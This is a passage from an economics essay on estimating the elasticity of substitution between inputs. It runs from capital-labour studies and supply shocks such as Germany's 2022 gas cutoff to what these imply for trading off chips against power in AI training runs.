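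Spending on the two inputs gives the same estimate of σ. The third factory faces four times the relative wage of the first but uses only twice the capital per worker, so it spends half as much on capital per dollar of wages. A regression of the log ratio of capital spending to wages on the log relative wage has slope σ − 1, here −0.5. If σ were 1, the spending ratio would be the same in all three towns.

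In the three-factory case it was safe to drop the efficiency term because all three had the same technology. In real data the term varies and economists can't observe it. Most of the disagreement about σ comes from their different assumptions about the efficiency term.

### Why early estimates came out near one

Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow ran the first regression of this type in 1961. Few countries had usable figures for capital, so they used a version of the cost-minimising condition that needs only data on labour:

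$$\ln\frac{Y}{L} = \text{constant} + (1-\sigma)\ln A_L + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

Here p is the price of the product, and the condition also requires the product's market to be competitive. They compared each of 24 industries across up to 19 countries and took σ from the slope of value added per worker on the wage. Most of their estimates fell between 0.7 and 1.

Differences in worker efficiency between countries can distort this comparison. If workers in one country are twice as efficient as in another and earn twice as much for that reason alone, firms in both countries use the same capital per unit of effective labour, and output per worker is twice as high where the wage is twice as high. The slope is then 1, whatever the true σ is. Actual wage gaps reflect both efficiency and other factors, so the estimate falls somewhere between σ and 1. Economists had noticed this problem by the 1960s.

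Data for one country over time avoid that comparison. Robert Lucas used such data in 1969 to estimate σ at 0.3 to 0.5 for American manufacturing. Ernst Berndt then built better series for 1929 to 1968 and reported in 1976 that σ did not differ significantly from 1. Economists have often cited his paper to justify using a Cobb-Douglas function for a whole economy.

Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, traced Berndt's result to the assumption that technical progress is neutral, which removes the efficiency term from the regression. In the United States after the Second World War, capital per worker rose steadily while the shares of income going to capital and labour hardly changed. With neutral progress, only σ = 1 fits that pattern, because the shares would otherwise have changed as capital per worker rose. Antràs repeated Berndt's regressions on the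 American private sector for 1948 to 1998 and again found a σ close to 1. When he allowed for biased progress, the estimates were generally significantly below 1.

He also ran each regression in both directions. Regressing the input ratio on the price ratio gives σ, and regressing the price ratio on the input ratio gives 1/σ. Under ordinary least squares, the first estimate of σ equals the second multiplied by R², the fraction of the variation that the line explains. For the three factories, R² is 0.99 and the two estimates are 0.500 and 0.505. If R² were 0.6 and the first estimate were 0.5, the second would be 0.83, so the direction of the regression alone could determine whether the inputs look strongly or weakly complementary.

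### Substitution or biased technical progress

Allowing for biased progress raises a harder problem. Suppose that over several decades the wage doubles relative to the rental price of capital and capital per worker also doubles, so the shares stay constant, roughly as in the American data. Suppose also that labour's efficiency doubles relative to capital's. The regression equation then predicts that capital per worker will change by a factor of

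$$2^{\sigma}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\sigma-1} = 2$$

σ cancels out. With σ = 0.3, the higher wage raises capital per worker by a factor of 1.23 and the change in efficiency raises it by a factor of 1.62. With σ = 3, the higher wage would raise capital per worker eightfold, and the change in efficiency cuts the result to a quarter of that. Both histories look identical in the data.

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*, proved the general result that time series of output, inputs and marginal products can't identify σ if technical progress may take any form, because for almost any σ, some path of biased progress fits the data exactly. Diamond and McFadden had circulated this result in a 1965 manuscript. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*,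 compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone. When both supply and demand shift, the observed points trace out neither curve, so an economist needs something that moves supply without moving demand. Estimating σ likewise requires something that moves relative input prices but is unrelated to the bias of technical progress.

The most common response is to assume how the bias changed over time. If labour's efficiency grows relative to capital's at a steady rate, its effect on the log of the input ratio is linear in time, and a time trend in the regression controls for it. Antràs and many later authors estimated σ this way and typically found values below 1. Grossman and Oberfield object that nobody can test whether the bias was steady without already knowing σ. They add that a trend can absorb most of the long-run movement in wages and capital, leaving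 short-run fluctuations, and firms adjust less to a temporary price change than to a lasting one. The regression may therefore measure how far firms can substitute with equipment already installed, the "clay" of the previous section. Chirinko and Mallick used only the slow movements in prices and still found an industry-level σ of about 0.4, so the short-run problem doesn't seem to explain all of the low estimates.

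Klump, McAdam and Willman (2007) estimated the production function and the first-order conditions for capital and labour as a system, with σ constrained to be the same in every equation. Including the production function adds information on the growth of total output, which a regression on ratios ignores. They also normalised the function. Together, their American estimates of σ and those of Antràs range from 0.5 to 0.9.

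León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested this approach on artificial data. They generated many data sets with known σ and technical progress, then checked which methods recovered the true values. Estimating the equations as a system worked better than estimating single equations, especially with normalisation. They concluded that, contrary to the prevailing view, economists can identify σ and biased technical progress together under some conditions.

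The test shows that the method works when technical progress follows the kind of path the method assumes, but not that actual progress follows such a path. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) themselves showed that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias estimates of σ. *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applied the system to Canadian data and found that neither σ nor the factor biases were well determined. Poor data are unlikely to explain this, because Canada's statistics treat measurement problems consistently, whereas earlier work on American and European data had to improvise. The system constrains the estimates somewhat, but the impossibility result still limits what it can establish.

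### Finding price changes from outside

Instead of modelling technical progress, other economists have looked for changes in input prices that are unrelated to it.

In a 2014 paper, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ from the fall in the price of investment goods, which was due in large part to cheaper computers and equipment. They compared long-run changes across countries to test whether capital's share of income rose more where investment goods had become cheaper more quickly. Their regression uses the condition for capital alone, in which the log change in capital's share equals 1 − σ times the log change in the rental price relative to the price of output. They estimated σ at 1.25. With that value, a 25% fall in the relative price of capital raises a capital share of 35% to 37.6%. With σ = 0.5, the share would fall to 30.3%, because firms would buy more capital but not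 enough to offset its lower price.

This finding drew a lot of attention because it offered an explanation for the worldwide decline in labour's share of income, but it was also criticised on three counts. Karabarbounis and Neiman assumed either neutral progress or progress that raises only labour's efficiency, and Grossman and Oberfield note that many proposed explanations for the decline involve neither. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short argued that the rental price must also include changes in the real interest rate. They estimated a σ slightly below 1 with that adjustment or with a different selection of data. Grossman and Oberfield add that cheaper capital also leads people to acquire more skills. If capital and skills are complements, this raises capital's share further, and a regression that omits skills overestimates σ.

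Data on individual factories make it easier to separate the effects of prices from those of technology. In *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, Raval (2018) compared American manufacturing plants in areas with different wages. Better technology at local plants could itself raise wages, so he used wage differences that arise for other reasons. One is the local climate, since people accept lower wages to live in pleasant places. Another is national growth in industries outside manufacturing, which raises wages most in areas that already have many jobs in those industries. His plant-level estimates of σ range from 0.3 to 0.5.

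The σ of a plant need not be the σ of an economy, as Houthakker's example of rigid producers and a flexible industry showed. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, worked out how to get from one to the other. When wages rise, each plant uses more capital per worker. Plants that already use a lot of capital also see their costs rise less, so they can undercut the others and gain customers. In the simplest version of the model, the aggregate elasticity is

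$$\sigma_{agg} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma + \chi\,\varepsilon, \qquad \chi = \sum_i \frac{(\alpha_i-\alpha)^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\theta_i$$

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when its price rises by one percent. α_i is capital's share of cost in plant i, θ_i is that plant's share of all spending on capital and labour, and α is the overall capital share. The index χ measures how much capital shares differ between plants, from zero if they are all the same to one if some plants use only capital and the rest use only labour.

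If two plants of equal size have capital shares of 20% and 40%, then α is 30% and χ is 0.01/0.21, or 0.048. With σ = 0.4 within plants and ε = 4, the aggregate elasticity is 0.57. Even a twofold difference in capital shares therefore raises the aggregate elasticity less than 0.2 above the within-plant elasticity.

Oberfield and Raval used the American manufacturing census to measure the distribution of techniques that Houthakker had assumed. They estimate an aggregate elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, about a third of which comes from business shifting between plants. The elasticity fell slightly between 1972 and 2007. They calculate that allowing for plants opening and closing makes this baseline estimate an upper limit. If producers also develop new technologies in response to prices, the elasticity lies between the baseline and 1.

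This design is the most convincing of those described so far because it relies least on assumptions about how technology changes over time. But extending the plant estimates to the whole sector requires a model of competition, and the estimates cover only manufacturing, a small part of a modern economy. The plant-level range of 0.3 to 0.5 is the closer parallel for a single training run, since a run can't gain flexibility from customers who switch to another producer.

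### Correcting the literature as a whole

Two groups have collected and compared the published estimates. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, gathered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They estimated the long-run σ for the American economy at 0.45 to 0.87 and rejected the Cobb-Douglas function throughout. Most of the differences between studies came from how researchers modelled technical progress.

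In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies, covering more than 100 countries. The mean is 0.9 when every study counts equally. They argue that this mean is too high because researchers and journals selectively report and publish results.

A negative σ makes no economic sense, so a researcher who gets one will suspect the data or the method and try again. An estimate equally far above the true value looks plausible, so researchers publish it. These decisions may improve individual papers, but together they bias the average upward. The bias should be largest among imprecise estimates, which stray furthest from the true value in both directions. Gechert and colleagues therefore regressed the published estimates on their standard errors. Without selection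 the slope should be zero, but they found a slope of 0.88. An estimate with a standard error of 0.5 is therefore on average 0.44 higher than a perfectly precise one. The intercept, 0.49, is the predicted estimate when the standard error is zero and serves as the corrected mean.

Other evidence also suggests publication bias. By one method, positive estimates are six times more likely to be published than negative ones. Results that just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance outnumber those that just miss it by 30 to 9. Four more elaborate corrections for the bias gave means between 0.43 and 0.55.

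They then estimated what the literature would imply if every study had used the best methods, and got 0.3, with a 95% interval that reaches up to 0.6. Two preferences are enough to produce this number. They prefer differences between industries to differences between countries, because of a problem that already affected the 1961 study. They also prefer estimates that use the first-order condition for capital to those that use only the condition for labour. Regressions on the rental price of capital give a mean of 0.5, compared with 1.1 for regressions on the wage.

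The main weakness of the 0.3 estimate is its measure of the rental price. Most firms own their machines, so economists have to construct a rental price from interest rates, depreciation, taxes and the price of investment goods. Random errors in this price pull the estimated σ towards zero. If noise made up half of the variation in the measured price, a true σ of 0.6 would be estimated as 0.3. Gechert and colleagues report that systems of equations give results similar to those from the capital condition, but this is only partly reassuring because the systems use the same constructed price. The correction for publication bias is also a weakness, since the methods used in precise studies may themselves produce low estimates. Gechert and colleagues tested this by using only the part of the standard error that depends on sample size. The corrected mean was then 0.28, but the interval ran from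 0.04 to 0.47.

Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the spread in estimates to technical progress, while Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about it make little systematic difference. Read cautiously, the two surveys together suggest that σ for capital and labour is between 0.3 and 0.7, and that a value of 1 is very unlikely.

Lowering σ from 0.9 to 0.5 greatly reduces the most that output could grow if one input stayed fixed and the other became unlimited. The table gives this limit, using the stuck-input formula from the previous section. The third column assumes that labour accounts for 65% of cost. The last column applies the same σ to chips and power, with power at 29% of their combined cost, only to show the sensitivity.

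| Estimate | σ | Limit with labour fixed | Limit with power fixed, if σ were the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of published estimates | 0.9 | 48 times | 69,000 times |
| After correction for publication bias | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Best-practice methods | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

The corrected values imply that power is a tight limit on a training run, whereas the uncorrected average from the literature implies that power could never limit one.

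### AI in the production function

Recent papers have included AI in CES functions. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, tasks are weak links, meaning that they substitute poorly for one another, but machines and people are perfect substitutes within any one task. If wages rise, firms can give more tasks to machines, in addition to any response they would make with the division of tasks held fixed. The elasticity between total capital and total labour is therefore higher than the elasticity between tasks, so an estimate of about 0.5 for capital and labour implies a lower value for tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 study by Alwyn Young, who estimated a nested CES with capital, labour and intermediate goods and found a capital-labour σ of 0.4 to 0.5.

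In their simulations, a low σ limits the gains as machines improve and take over more tasks. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060, because the tasks that still depend on people limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call the paper very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's answers to measure how many tasks had been automated, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

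Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimated a σ for AI capital directly in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper. They used a nested CES in which skilled labour and equipment form a bundle, and AI capital combines with that bundle. To measure AI capital, they regressed the release prices of chips in Epoch AI's database of AI chips on speed, memory and power rating. They treated the year-to-year price change that these features don't explain as the change in the quality-adjusted price, which fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. At constant 2019 prices, the stock of AI capital rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024.

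They estimate σ between AI capital and the bundle at about 0.89, so the two are weak complements. AI's weight in production is about 2.4%. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1%. Doubling AI's weight at the same price lowers output by 1.9%, because production then depends more on an input that the economy has very little of.

The estimate of σ = 0.89 should be read with caution, because estimating σ here means separating a small price effect from a much larger shift in demand, using only a few years of data. If the price of AI capital fell by 27% a year from 2018 to 2024, it ended at 15% of its starting level. With σ = 0.89, that decline alone would have reduced spending on AI relative to the bundle by about a fifth. Instead, the value of the stock at current prices rose roughly sixfold. Almost all of that growth must come from something other than the response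 to price, such as AI becoming more useful or firms slowly catching up with a new technology.

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft on measuring AI in national accounts, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) start from the spending version of the regression, with slope σ − 1, and argue that two inputs are too few. Firms must reorganise their work before AI pays off, and statistics don't record most of that effort, so early data understate the long-run response to cheaper AI. The researchers also note that much of the measured investment comes from the few companies that build leading models, so an estimate for the economy may mostly describe those companies. When a firm rents AI through a cloud service, the accounts often record a purchase of services, and the capital never appears among the firm's inputs.

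### From capital and labour to chips and power

None of these estimates measures σ between chips and power. National accounts count chips, transformers and power stations all as capital, so the capital-labour σ describes how they trade off as a bundle against workers, not how they trade off against each other. Electricity that a data centre buys from the grid counts as an intermediate input, which most capital-labour studies leave out.

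Economists' methods for estimating σ carry over to AI training better than their numerical estimates do, but the methods' pitfalls carry over too. Suppose that chips and power combine in fixed proportions, so the true σ is 0. A new chip generation triples FLOP per chip and doubles FLOP per watt, so each chip draws 1.5 times as much power. Each chip also costs 1.5 times as much, while the price of power stays the same. Chips per megawatt and the price of power relative to a chip therefore both fall by a third. Regressing the first change on the second gives a slope of exactly 1. An economist who ignored the new technology would report a Cobb-Douglas function, even though no substitution is possible.

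Researchers can partly correct this problem for chips and power because chip makers publish each chip's speed and power draw, whereas growth economists have no published measure of a worker's efficiency. They can measure chips by the FLOP per second the chips can perform, and power by the FLOP per second it can support. In the example, both the ratio and the relative price then stay constant, which shows that the data contain no information about σ. The correction is only partial because developers choose which chips to buy, so part of any rise in FLOP per watt may be a response to expensive power. Treating the whole rise as technical progress would make the estimate of σ too low.

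A training run has more than two inputs, so a regression on two of them can miss substitution toward the others. If power becomes expensive, a developer might stretch a run from 72 days to 108 and use a third fewer chips and a third less power. Chips per megawatt stay the same, so a regression on chips and power alone would suggest that the developer could not adjust, even though it substituted time for both. Grossman and Oberfield make the same point about economies with several types of capital and labour, where the elasticity between any two inputs depends on which other prices and quantities stay fixed.

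The capital-labour literature is most relevant to a different pair, researchers and research compute, which are forms of labour and capital respectively. Its elasticity estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 would make them complements. But Forethought's objections about fast adjustment and extrapolation apply here too, so running the same first-order-condition regression on what AI laboratories pay for staff and compute is a more direct test. For power, the closest evidence comes from cases where war, weather or regulation suddenly cut off the supply of energy or another input, because these events were unrelated to how efficiently firms were using it.

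## What happened when one input was cut off

When the price of an input rises slowly, firms have time to adopt new technology, so the effect mixes substitution with technical progress. A sudden shortage gives them less time to do this. If a pipeline closes in June, factories have nearly the same machines and skills in July as they had in May, so any rise in output per unit of gas comes mostly from substitution. An economist still has to estimate how much of the input was actually lost and what output would have been without the shortage.

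Suppose one input falls to a fraction g of its reference level while the others stay where they were. The normalised CES function gives

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[\pi g^{\rho} + (1-\pi)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Under fixed proportions, output falls to g, whatever the input's share of cost. The table gives the percentage loss of output for an input with a 1% share, roughly natural gas's share of German spending before 2022.

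| Cut in the input | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 30 | 11 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 41% | 41 | 25 | 8 | 0.5 |

In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) base their argument on the 20% row, where raising σ from 0 to 0.05 cuts the loss from 20% to 2.7%, so even a very small elasticity makes a large difference.

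The size of the cut matters just as much. At σ = 0.05, going from a 20% cut to a 30% cut makes the loss four times as large. This is because of the stuck-input limit: with π = 1% and σ = 0.05, output can't exceed 1.27 times the input's own level, which starts to bind once the input falls below about 79% of normal. Below that point, output falls almost in proportion to the input. A low elasticity therefore protects an economy from a modest shortage of a cheap input, but does little against a deep one.

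### The German gas forecasts of 2022

Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia when Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Less than two weeks later, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, in *What if?*, estimated what a sudden end to Russian energy imports would cost. They forecast a loss of 0.5% to 3% of GDP in the short run. (Moll and Schularick worked on both papers, and the later one gives the range as 1% to 3%.)

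The forecast used an aggregate CES function like the one above and a much larger model with 30 industries in 40 countries. In the larger model, nested CES functions link the industries, and firms can import products that take a lot of gas to make. The largest loss in the simulations was 2.3% of national expenditure, which is household and government spending plus investment. Bachmann and colleagues rounded this up to 3% because the model left out some effects, such as the loss of jobs when consumers spend less.

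They also had a formula for checking the result by hand. Let s₀ and s₁ be the share of national expenditure that goes on gas before and after the cut, and let m be the quantity of gas imported. Then

$$\Delta\ln(\text{national expenditure}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(s_0+s_1)\,\Delta\ln m$$

The first unit of gas lost costs the economy the old price and the last unit costs the new, higher price, so the formula uses the average of gas's shares of national expenditure before and after the cut. If imports fall by 30% and the share rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is about 1%. The calculation doesn't require a value for σ, because a low σ makes the price of gas rise steeply, which raises s₁. The formula can also be used to check forecasts of larger losses. Even if gas took 20% of national expenditure after the cut, the loss would be just under 4%, and a 12% loss would require a share of around 70%.

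Others forecast much larger losses. The union-financed research institute IMK predicted a loss of 6%. The economist Tom Krebs, in a study that Germany's trade union federation paid for, gave 8% and 12% for two scenarios. The consultancy Prognos, working for a business association, gave 12.7%. The Bundesbank's figure was 5.1%. Most academic economists in an April 2022 survey expected losses of no more than 5%.

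The public case for the large numbers was close to a fixed-proportions model applied along the whole supply chain. The argument was that 20% less gas would mean 20% less glass, 20% fewer bottles and therefore less medicine. Industry leaders were often right about their own plants, since nobody can convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, though a German manufacturer did convert one later. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work", and Germany kept buying Russian gas.

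### The outcome

Russia cut the flow through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% of capacity in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, the loss of Russian gas equalled 41% of Germany's usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points, but Germany also put more gas than usual into storage, so consumption had to fall by about 20%. Industry used 26% less, households 17% less and power stations 2% less.

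With σ = 0, industrial production would have fallen by 26%, but it hardly fell. GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries, including chemicals, paper and metals, dropped by almost 20%. These industries account for about 16% of industrial output, so their decline reduced the total by roughly 3%. The rest of industry declined only slightly.

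The gas share of national expenditure gives a rough estimate of σ. According to Moll and colleagues, it rose from about 1% to about 4%. In a CES function, the ratio of gas spending to all other spending changes by a factor of g^ρ. Here that factor is about 4.1 and g is 0.8, so ρ ≈ −6.4 and σ ≈ 0.14. With these values, the function gives an output loss of 0.5%. The 4% is a monthly peak, though, and it reflects prices in a European market where every country was trying to fill its storage, so 0.14 is probably too low for the winter as a whole.

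### Objections to the German test

Some of the saving came from plants that made less. Moll and colleagues had no figures on gas use by industry, so they could not show whether output in chemicals or glass fell by less than gas use did. In a single plant, σ may have been very close to zero. The chemicals company BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site and replaced the ammonia with supplies from its plants abroad, including in the United States, and from other producers. Germany substituted imported ammonia for gas, even though the German plant itself just made less. Production moved between producers, as in Houthakker's industry of rigid firms. An AI developer can similarly rent a data centre in a country with spare power, which makes a larger run possible without changing σ between chips and power at any site.

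The larger qualification is that Germany didn't have to adjust alone, which James Hamilton, an economist who studies oil shocks, argued in a comment published with the paper was the biggest reason for the mild outcome. Germany's pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but it also exported much less to its neighbours, so its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Demand fell across Europe, and European buyers paid extremely high prices to divert tankers of liquefied gas from other markets. The German economy therefore went through a shortage of about 20%, half of what Russia had cut off. If Germany had found no replacement, the last row of the table would apply, with losses of 8% at σ = 0.1 and 25% at σ = 0.05. The outcome is good evidence against σ = 0 but weak evidence about what a 41% shortage would have done.

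Mild weather explains 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours that Germany saved, or 13%, although many Germans credited a mild winter for the savings. Moll and colleagues estimated this using heating degree days, which measure how far and for how long temperatures stay below 18°C. Germany had 2,736 in 2022, close to the long-run trend of about 2,850. A winter as cold as that of 2021 would have added about 61 terawatt-hours to demand.

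Critics also said that Germany got through only because it kept buying Russian gas until August. Those purchases came to about 100 terawatt-hours, and Germany still had 160 in storage at the end of the winter. So if consumption and other imports had stayed the same, it could have stopped buying in April and finished with its storage about 25% full. An earlier stop would probably have raised prices and reduced demand further.

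Government support also affected the result. A household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours in the past and now faced a price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour received a credit of €1,040, which was 80% of its past use multiplied by the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents. The credit did not depend on how much gas the household used that winter, so using one kilowatt-hour less still saved it the full 25 cents. The payments supported consumer spending and hence GDP, which might otherwise have fallen further for reasons unrelated to σ.

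Hamilton suspects that many people turned down their heating out of a sense of civic duty. This left more gas for factories, but it was a change in what people wanted, which a production function doesn't represent.

Hamilton points out that the simple CES calculation assumes all workers and machines stay employed, which rules out a recession. Moll and colleagues agree that leaving out this kind of effect was probably the biggest gap in the original forecast. In later models that included it, the worst case was a loss of 3% to 3.4% of GDP.

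The forecasts are for losses relative to a year without a cutoff, which nobody observed. For the most pessimistic forecasts to be right, Germany would have had to grow by around 12% without the cutoff, which is absurd. It is much harder to tell a loss of 1% from a loss of 3%, especially because German growth had been weak since 2019. Two of the three people judging the forecast had helped to make it, although Hamilton, the third, reached much the same verdict.

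### Parts from Japan

A much lower estimate of the elasticity comes from the earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan on 11 March 2011. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points in a month and did not return to its trend until July. American imports from Japan fell by about 20 points in April, once the last ships that left before the disaster had arrived.

Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, linked American customs and census records to each firm's foreign owners. They found that output at the American subsidiaries of Japanese multinationals fell immediately, by about the same percentage as their imports, which is what fixed proportions predict.

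They then estimated a nested production function for these firms. They used the months before the earthquake to work out each firm's productivity and normal input mix, and assumed that the technology and share parameters stayed the same in the following months. They chose the elasticities that best explained how output responded as the input mix shifted. Among the Japanese subsidiaries, σ was 0.2 between materials from different sources and 0.03 between all materials together and the bundle of labour and capital. For other firms that used Japanese parts, σ between materials was 0.42 to 0.62.

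At σ = 0.03, even an input that makes up only 5% of cost becomes the bottleneck once about 9% of it is missing. Gas is a standard commodity with a world market, whereas many of these subsidiaries imported parts from their parent company, and few other suppliers would have been ready to make the same parts within weeks.

The disruption was also short. A firm that expects its parts to return by July has little reason to spend money on finding a new supplier in April, so the estimate may partly reflect a choice to wait. Boehm and colleagues caution that any elasticity is specific to the time horizon and kind of shock that produced it. The result applies better to a developer who loses a specialised component for a quarter than to one who faces several years of scarce electricity. Boehm and colleagues also had few monthly production figures, so they relied on firms' shipments.

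### Energy in the American economy

The oil shocks of the 1970s are more useful for longer horizons. In *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019) studied fossil energy in the United States from 1949 onwards. They combined capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, then combined the result with energy using a separate elasticity of substitution, σ.

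Energy's share of output closely followed the price of fuel from year to year. It jumped with the oil shocks of the 1970s and fell between 1981 and the late 1990s. With fixed proportions and unchanged technology, fuel use per unit of output is constant, so the share moves in proportion to the price. With σ = 1, the share wouldn't move at all. Hassler and colleagues concluded that σ is close to zero in the short run.

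The impossibility result of Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez applies here too, because some path of technology could reconcile these data with a much higher σ. Hassler and colleagues reply that such a path would need very large jumps in technology from one year to the next, which they consider implausible. This argument is stronger for annual data on a volatile price than it would be for wages, which change slowly.

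Given a near-zero σ, they could calculate how efficiently the economy used energy in each year. Energy-saving technology had barely improved for decades, but it began improving quickly in the 1970s as oil prices rose, while improvements in technology that saves capital and labour slowed. They read this as a shift in research effort from saving capital and labour to saving energy, though other causes of the 1970s productivity slowdown could produce a similar pattern.

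The economy responds far more flexibly over decades than it does in a single year. Hassler and colleagues project that energy's share of output will settle at around 7%, whereas it would rise towards 100% if technology did not respond. In a Cobb-Douglas function, an input's share also stays stable as the input becomes scarcer. They are less sure of the long-run share than of the short-run elasticity, because their estimate of the share varies more with the data and methods. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, built the same combination of a rigid short run and a flexible long run into a global model.

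Improvements in FLOP per watt are AI's version of energy-saving technology. Since Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 already includes them, only the additional improvement caused by expensive power should count toward σ.

Power also accounts for a much larger share of cost than gas did. It makes up 29% of the combined cost of chips and power infrastructure, so the German result does not carry over. With σ = 0.14, a 20% shortage of gas reduces the economy's output by 0.5%, but a 20% shortage of power would shrink a training run by 9.5%. Even with σ = 1, the run would shrink by 6%.

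### Chips under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded first with the A800, a modified A100, and in 2023 with the H800, a modified H100. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 in training but exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its December 2024 technical report, the engineers dealt with the slower links partly by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. They substituted one input for another within each chip, giving up 15% of its processing units to get more out of its connections.

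The cutoff seems to have only slightly reduced the FLOP DeepSeek got from each chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 2.8 million chip-hours, this is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about a fifth below the figure for Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which doubles a chip's peak speed, so its chips ran much further below their peak than Meta's did. Using 8-bit arithmetic and activating few parameters per token would also help a developer with all the chips it wanted, so DeepSeek's use of these techniques is not evidence that scarcity caused it to adopt them.

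Better engineering has not fully made up for the compute shortage. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP. DeepSeek planned to close the gap with more compute.

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, responded differently, by using more chips and more power. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which has 384 chips, with an Nvidia rack of 72 chips. Huawei's system did 1.7 times as much computation per second and drew 3.9 times as much power, so it needed 2.3 times as much energy per FLOP. That tradeoff suits a country with plenty of electricity and few advanced chips. The comparison shows that developers who can't get the best chips can use more power to make up for it, and that the older technology determines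 how much more they need. Estimating σ would also require knowing how far developers would make this substitution as prices changed.

Computing σ from the controls would require g, the fraction of the normal chip supply that reached Chinese developers, and no one outside those companies knows it. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began. According to SemiAnalysis, many of the processors in Huawei's system came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary, and much of the memory came from Huawei's earlier stockpiles. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Washington also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed sales again a few months later. If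 stockpiles and smuggling replaced much of the missing supply, good Chinese models do not prove that σ is high, just as Norwegian gas did not prove it for Germany.

### Power and memory shortages

Developers short of electricity have mostly looked for more of it. When xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis, the local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company ran gas turbines on site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed them, counted 35 in the spring of 2025. The turbines replaced grid power at a higher cost and with more local pollution, while the ratio of chips to power stayed roughly the same. Like Germany's purchases of liquefied gas, this replaced one source of an input with another, so it does not measure σ between chips and power.

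Microsoft came closer to a real test. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in, because the company lacked enough finished buildings with power. A firm that leaves chips in storage is on the flat part of a right-angled isoquant, where one more chip adds nothing. Slowing every chip down, as the clock-speed model suggests, would not have helped, since a stored chip also lacks a rack, cooling and a network connection. But this is one executive's remark about one moment, and Microsoft orders its chips long before its buildings are ready. The remark describes the clay stage, after the sites are fixed, and not how the company would plan its next ones.

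Memory became scarce at about the same time. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, a leading maker, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for the following year. In December, its competitor Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. AI developers were outbidding PC buyers for factory capacity, much as Europe outbid Asia for gas, so the shortage was smaller for frontier developers than for the market as a whole. Training could continue with the usual amount of memory per chip, so the growth in training during the shortage is weak evidence about whether developers could have managed with less.

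## Controlled experiments on model training

Researchers who train small models can choose the inputs, measure the result and repeat the run with a different mix, whereas economists who study a shortage have to estimate what output would have been without it. With enough runs, the researchers can trace an isoquant directly. They measure output by the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token, so a lower loss means a better model.

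### Model size and data

The standard method comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the losses:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

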